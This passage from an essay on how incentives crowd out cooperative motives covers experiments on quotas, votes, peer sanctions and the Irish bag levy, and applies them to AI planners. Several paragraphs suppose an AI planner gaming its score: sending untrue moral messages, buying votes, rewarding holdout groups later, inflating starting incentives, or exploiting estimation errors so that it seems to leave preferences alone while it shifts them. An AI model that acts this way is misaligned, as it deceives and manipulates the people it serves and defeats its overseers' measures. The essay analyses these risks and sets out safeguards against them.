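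After at least eight rounds, five groups learned that nobody was allowed to spend more than one month. Each villager had a one in sixteen chance of being inspected per round, too low to make a selfish person obey. The researchers measured restraint as the gap between a villager's choice and the choice that would have earned them the most, given what the others did.

| Rounds | Average months collecting firewood | Restraint, in months |
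|---|---|---|
| Before the quota | 4.32 | 3.20 |
| First three with the quota | 2.60 | 4.96 |
| Last three with the quota | 4.13 | 1.66 |

The first three rounds alone suggested crowding in. By the end, though, villagers were collecting about as much firewood as before the quota. Because the risk of a fine now gave even selfish players a reason to collect less, collecting the same amount meant showing much less restraint. Restraint had almost disappeared in four of the five groups and had increased in the fifth.

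The other nine groups had no quota but could talk for three minutes between rounds. Their restraint rose from 3.19 months to 4.34 and stayed there. Every group got either a quota or a chance to talk, so the experiment can't show how restraint would have changed with neither. But the contrast suggests that agreeing among themselves did more for villagers' motives than a rule outsiders announced and hardly enforced.

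Weak enforcement doesn't always end this way, since a small fine increased villagers' restraint in the other Cárdenas experiment described earlier. Payments may also be safer than quotas. *Temporary PES do not crowd out and may crowd in* (Moros, Vélez and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments with 676 Colombian farmers. Conservation was no lower after payments ended than before they began, whereas it tended to fall over time among farmers who were never paid.

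Sending a moral message takes an AI planner almost no resources, so such messages are easy to abuse. A planner scored on contributions would learn to send whichever message raised them, whether or not it was true. The planner's owner should therefore write the message and not let the planner change it.

### Rules that people vote for

Voting on a rule could make it feel less controlling, and the vote shows people how many others support the rule. Tyran and Feld tested this in the public goods game with Swiss students mentioned earlier. They reported the study in *Why People Obey the Law* (2002) and later published it as *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent* (2006).

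Students played a game once, in groups of three. Each had 20 points, and every point contributed to a shared fund returned half a point to each member. Someone who kept all 20 points ended up 10 points better off than if they had contributed them all. A rule required full contributions. A fine of 4 points for breaking it was too small to deter a selfish player, but a fine of 14 was large enough.

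| Fine | Contributions when the experimenters decided | Contributions when the group voted for the fine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | Not applicable |
| 4 points | 38% | 64% |
| 14 points | 93% | 96% |

Tyran and Feld could check whether groups that voted for a fine were already more cooperative, because each student said in advance what they would contribute under every possible result of the vote. Contributions depended far more on the result than on how the student had voted. Students who voted for the small fine contributed 62 percent if it passed and 17 percent if it failed, while those who voted against it contributed 68 percent and 23 percent.

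Students' expectations seem to explain why. They expected the other two members to contribute about 25 percent if neither had voted for the fine, and about 95 percent if both had. The higher expectation gave conditional cooperators good reason to contribute.

When a group voted against the small fine, however, contributions were only 22 percent. In a longer game with 128 rural Colombians, described by Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, groups that rejected a proposed fine cooperated well at first, but their cooperation slowly declined. It stayed high only where a fine was in force. Tyran and Feld's students played only once, so their experiment can't show how long the benefit of a vote lasts or whether it would continue if the fine were removed.

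Votes help only if people take them as a sign that others will cooperate. An AI planner scored on votes could win them by giving most players a larger share of the money, and a yes vote would then be weak evidence that anyone is willing to contribute. People would do better to vote on a rule that the planner can't change afterwards.

### Peer sanctions and recognition

A fine may look greedy when the planner who imposes it profits from it, but it is more likely to look like honest disapproval when a peer pays to impose it and gets nothing back. Some researchers reshuffle groups after every round so that nobody can benefit from improving someone else's behaviour. Even then, people who have held back contributions give more after a peer fines them.

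Disapproval can raise cooperation even without a fine. In an experiment with 140 American and French students, players could either fine each other or send points that expressed disapproval and had no effect on earnings. Both raised contributions to similar levels. After the experimenters removed these options, players who had been fined contributed more than players who had received only disapproval. This is mildly reassuring about peer fines, although it compares them with disapproval rather than with no sanctions.

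Peer sanctions can be expensive, and people can misuse them. When 1,120 students in sixteen places around the world could fine each other, cooperation rose, but in many countries average earnings were lower than without fines. Some students punished the people who had contributed most. This was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation, so peer sanctions may fail where a group most needs help. People on an online platform could also use them against rivals.

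Recognition appeals to people's concern for their image, but payment can work against it. Among 217 American volunteer firefighters, small payments increased turnout in those who cared little about their image but had no detectable effect on those who cared a lot. In the Zambian condom-selling experiment, hairdressers who earned stars on a public display instead of money sold more than the paid groups or the volunteers.

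People seem to cooperate more when others will know what they did. In a game with 180 Colombian fishermen, the prospect of a private reminder about the harm done by not contributing had no effect on average contributions, but the prospect of a public one raised them substantially. Recognition costs little, but people can exploit it by doing only what others can see.

### Changing the planner's score

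An AI planner has no reason to choose these gentler designs unless they raise its score. One remedy is to base part of that score on how much people cooperate without an incentive. Each period, the system's owner could switch off the incentive for a few randomly chosen people and measure how much they still cooperate.

In the model of a planner that keeps cooperation at 0.80 while the motive falls, suppose each period's score is the average of cooperation with and without the incentive. A planner that never offers an incentive scores 0.60 every period. The planner that keeps cooperation at 0.80 scores 0.70 at first and 0.55 by period 5, but its cumulative score doesn't fall behind until the eighth period.

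The new score therefore protects the motive only if developers also judge the planner over a long enough time. But Carroll and colleagues point out that a longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. A system trained over twenty steps can learn a ten-step manipulation that one trained over three steps can't.

Scoring unrewarded cooperation would lower average cooperation only slightly, from 0.80 to 0.79 if 5 percent of people lost the incentive in the first period. The main danger is that the planner learns to reward these people later for what they did while the incentive was off, so that their cooperation is no longer unrewarded. The owner would need to block such rewards and keep a separate measure of motives that never affects the score.

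Another remedy is to limit how fast the incentive can rise. Consultants who reviewed the Irish levy in 2008 suggested allowing increases of up to 10 percent a year. They wanted to make the levy more flexible, not to protect motives, and the government had not adopted the idea by mid-2016. The same limit would slow the planner in the model, which otherwise raises its incentive by 20 percent each period:

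| After five periods | Incentive | Motive | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Rises of at most 10 percent | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.68 |

The limit saves little of the motive, and cooperation falls from the first period onwards. That fall is a drawback, but it makes the loss of motive visible. A planner could get around the limit by starting with a larger incentive than necessary, so the owner should cap the starting level too. Nobody seems to have tested either remedy on people, or even in a simulation with motives that can erode.

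### Penalising shifts in preferences

Designers could also penalise a system directly for changing what people want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, developed such a penalty for systems that choose what to show users, such as videos or news. It has four steps:

1. Train a network on records of what users saw and what they chose. The network learns to infer each user's changing preferences from those choices.
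2. Use the network to simulate how preferences would change under a new recommender.
3. Choose a baseline, meaning the preferences users would have if the system had not shifted them.
4. Value each item a user picks twice, once by the user's simulated preferences and once by the baseline. The gap between the two values measures the shift.

In symbols, the shift is the sum over time of

*x* · *u*(actual) − *x* · *u*(baseline)

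where *x* describes the item and *u* the preferences, so that *x* · *u* is how much the user values the item. Carroll and colleagues used two baselines. The first was the user's initial preferences. The second was what they call natural preferences, meaning those the user would develop if the recommender showed items at random. If designers subtract a third of each gap from the user's actual engagement, the resulting score is the average of the three values.

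Suppose a news service can push a user towards celebrity gossip or local news. The user's interest in gossip starts at 2 and would naturally rise to 3, but heavy exposure raises it to 7. Their interest in local news starts at 4 and would naturally stay there, but exposure raises it to 5. A system scored on engagement recommends gossip, which scores 7 while local news scores 5. With the penalty, each topic's score is the average of its three interest levels. Gossip then scores (2 + 3 + 7) / 3 = 4 and local news scores (4 + 4 + 5) / 3 = 4.3, so the system recommends local news.

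The researchers tested the penalty on simulated users whose preferences a recommender could profitably shift:

| Recommender | Value by actual preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced engagement by about 30 percent, which many companies would be reluctant to accept, but users mostly got things they would have valued without the system's influence.

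These figures come from recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. A real company would have to train and evaluate its system with the network's estimates, which could be wrong. In a test, the network estimated the combined value of an unpenalised recommender at 7.17, more than twice the true figure of 3.36, though it still correctly ranked the penalised recommender higher. But a system trained on such estimates may learn to exploit their errors, and would then appear to leave people's preferences alone while shifting them.

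The hardest problem is choosing the baseline. If the baseline is a person's initial preferences, all change counts as harm, including change that comes from learning or maturing. This baseline can also entrench earlier influence. In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, if Bob already believes them when the system starts, the system would keep him a believer, because that belief would be part of his initial preferences.

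A standard based on natural preferences allows for change, but someone has to define what is natural. Even random recommendations influence users, and nobody can observe how users would develop with free access to everything. Carroll and colleagues later consider avoiding the need for that definition by allowing only influence that every possible version of the person would prefer to inaction. In Bob's case, this rules out any influence, because the believer and the non-believer want opposite things.

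For a planner that sets incentives, the natural baseline would be people's motives without any incentive, which a holdout group could help to estimate. But penalising every departure from that baseline would also discourage crowding in, where an incentive strengthens a motive. The penalty would apply to the Irish bag levy, for example, which apparently made many shoppers feel guilty about forgetting their own bags. Penalising only the weakening of a motive avoids this, but then someone has to decide that a stronger motive is always better.

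### When fading motives matter less

An incentive that is large enough and never ends can work regardless of its effect on people's motives. Tyran and Feld's students contributed almost everything under a 14-point fine, whether or not they had voted for it. Even weak penalties can be worthwhile despite some crowding out. In *The Interaction of Legal and Social Norm Enforcement* (2010), legal penalties partly replaced the sanctions people imposed on each other, but compliance rose and enforcement cost less.

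Some motives are a poor foundation for cooperation. In the 1999 Irish survey, people generally favoured protecting the environment but were unwilling to take responsibility for their own actions. The students who fined the most generous players were acting on motives not worth preserving. Relying on goodwill can also be unfair, because generous people carry the burden for everyone else.

Incentives can reassure people who are willing to cooperate but fear that others will take advantage of them. In an experiment at Hokkaido University in Japan, participants cooperated more when they knew that others would be punished for not cooperating, even though they themselves would not be. They seem to have been willing to cooperate all along but held back by this fear.

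Plastic bags are well suited to a levy like Ireland's. Shops can count bags at the till, and Convery and colleagues put administrative costs at about 3 percent of revenue. The government can keep the levy in place permanently, and a shopper who avoids bags only to save money causes no more litter than one who cares about the countryside.

The case is weaker when enforcement is expensive. Under the Colombian study's payoff formula, a selfish villager whose neighbours all kept to the quota would have obeyed it only if the expected fine were about 43 points per month over the quota, seven times the actual level. Without a higher fine, this would have required inspecting each villager in more than two out of five rounds.

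Using payment to replace people's own motives fails when the planner can't measure what matters. A blood bank that pays by the pint still depends on donors' honesty about their health. An AI planner that pays for contributions to an online community has the same problem if it can count posts but can't tell whether they are true. Payment also fails as a replacement when the money runs out, as it often does in conservation programmes, because the programme then has only people's own motives to rely on.
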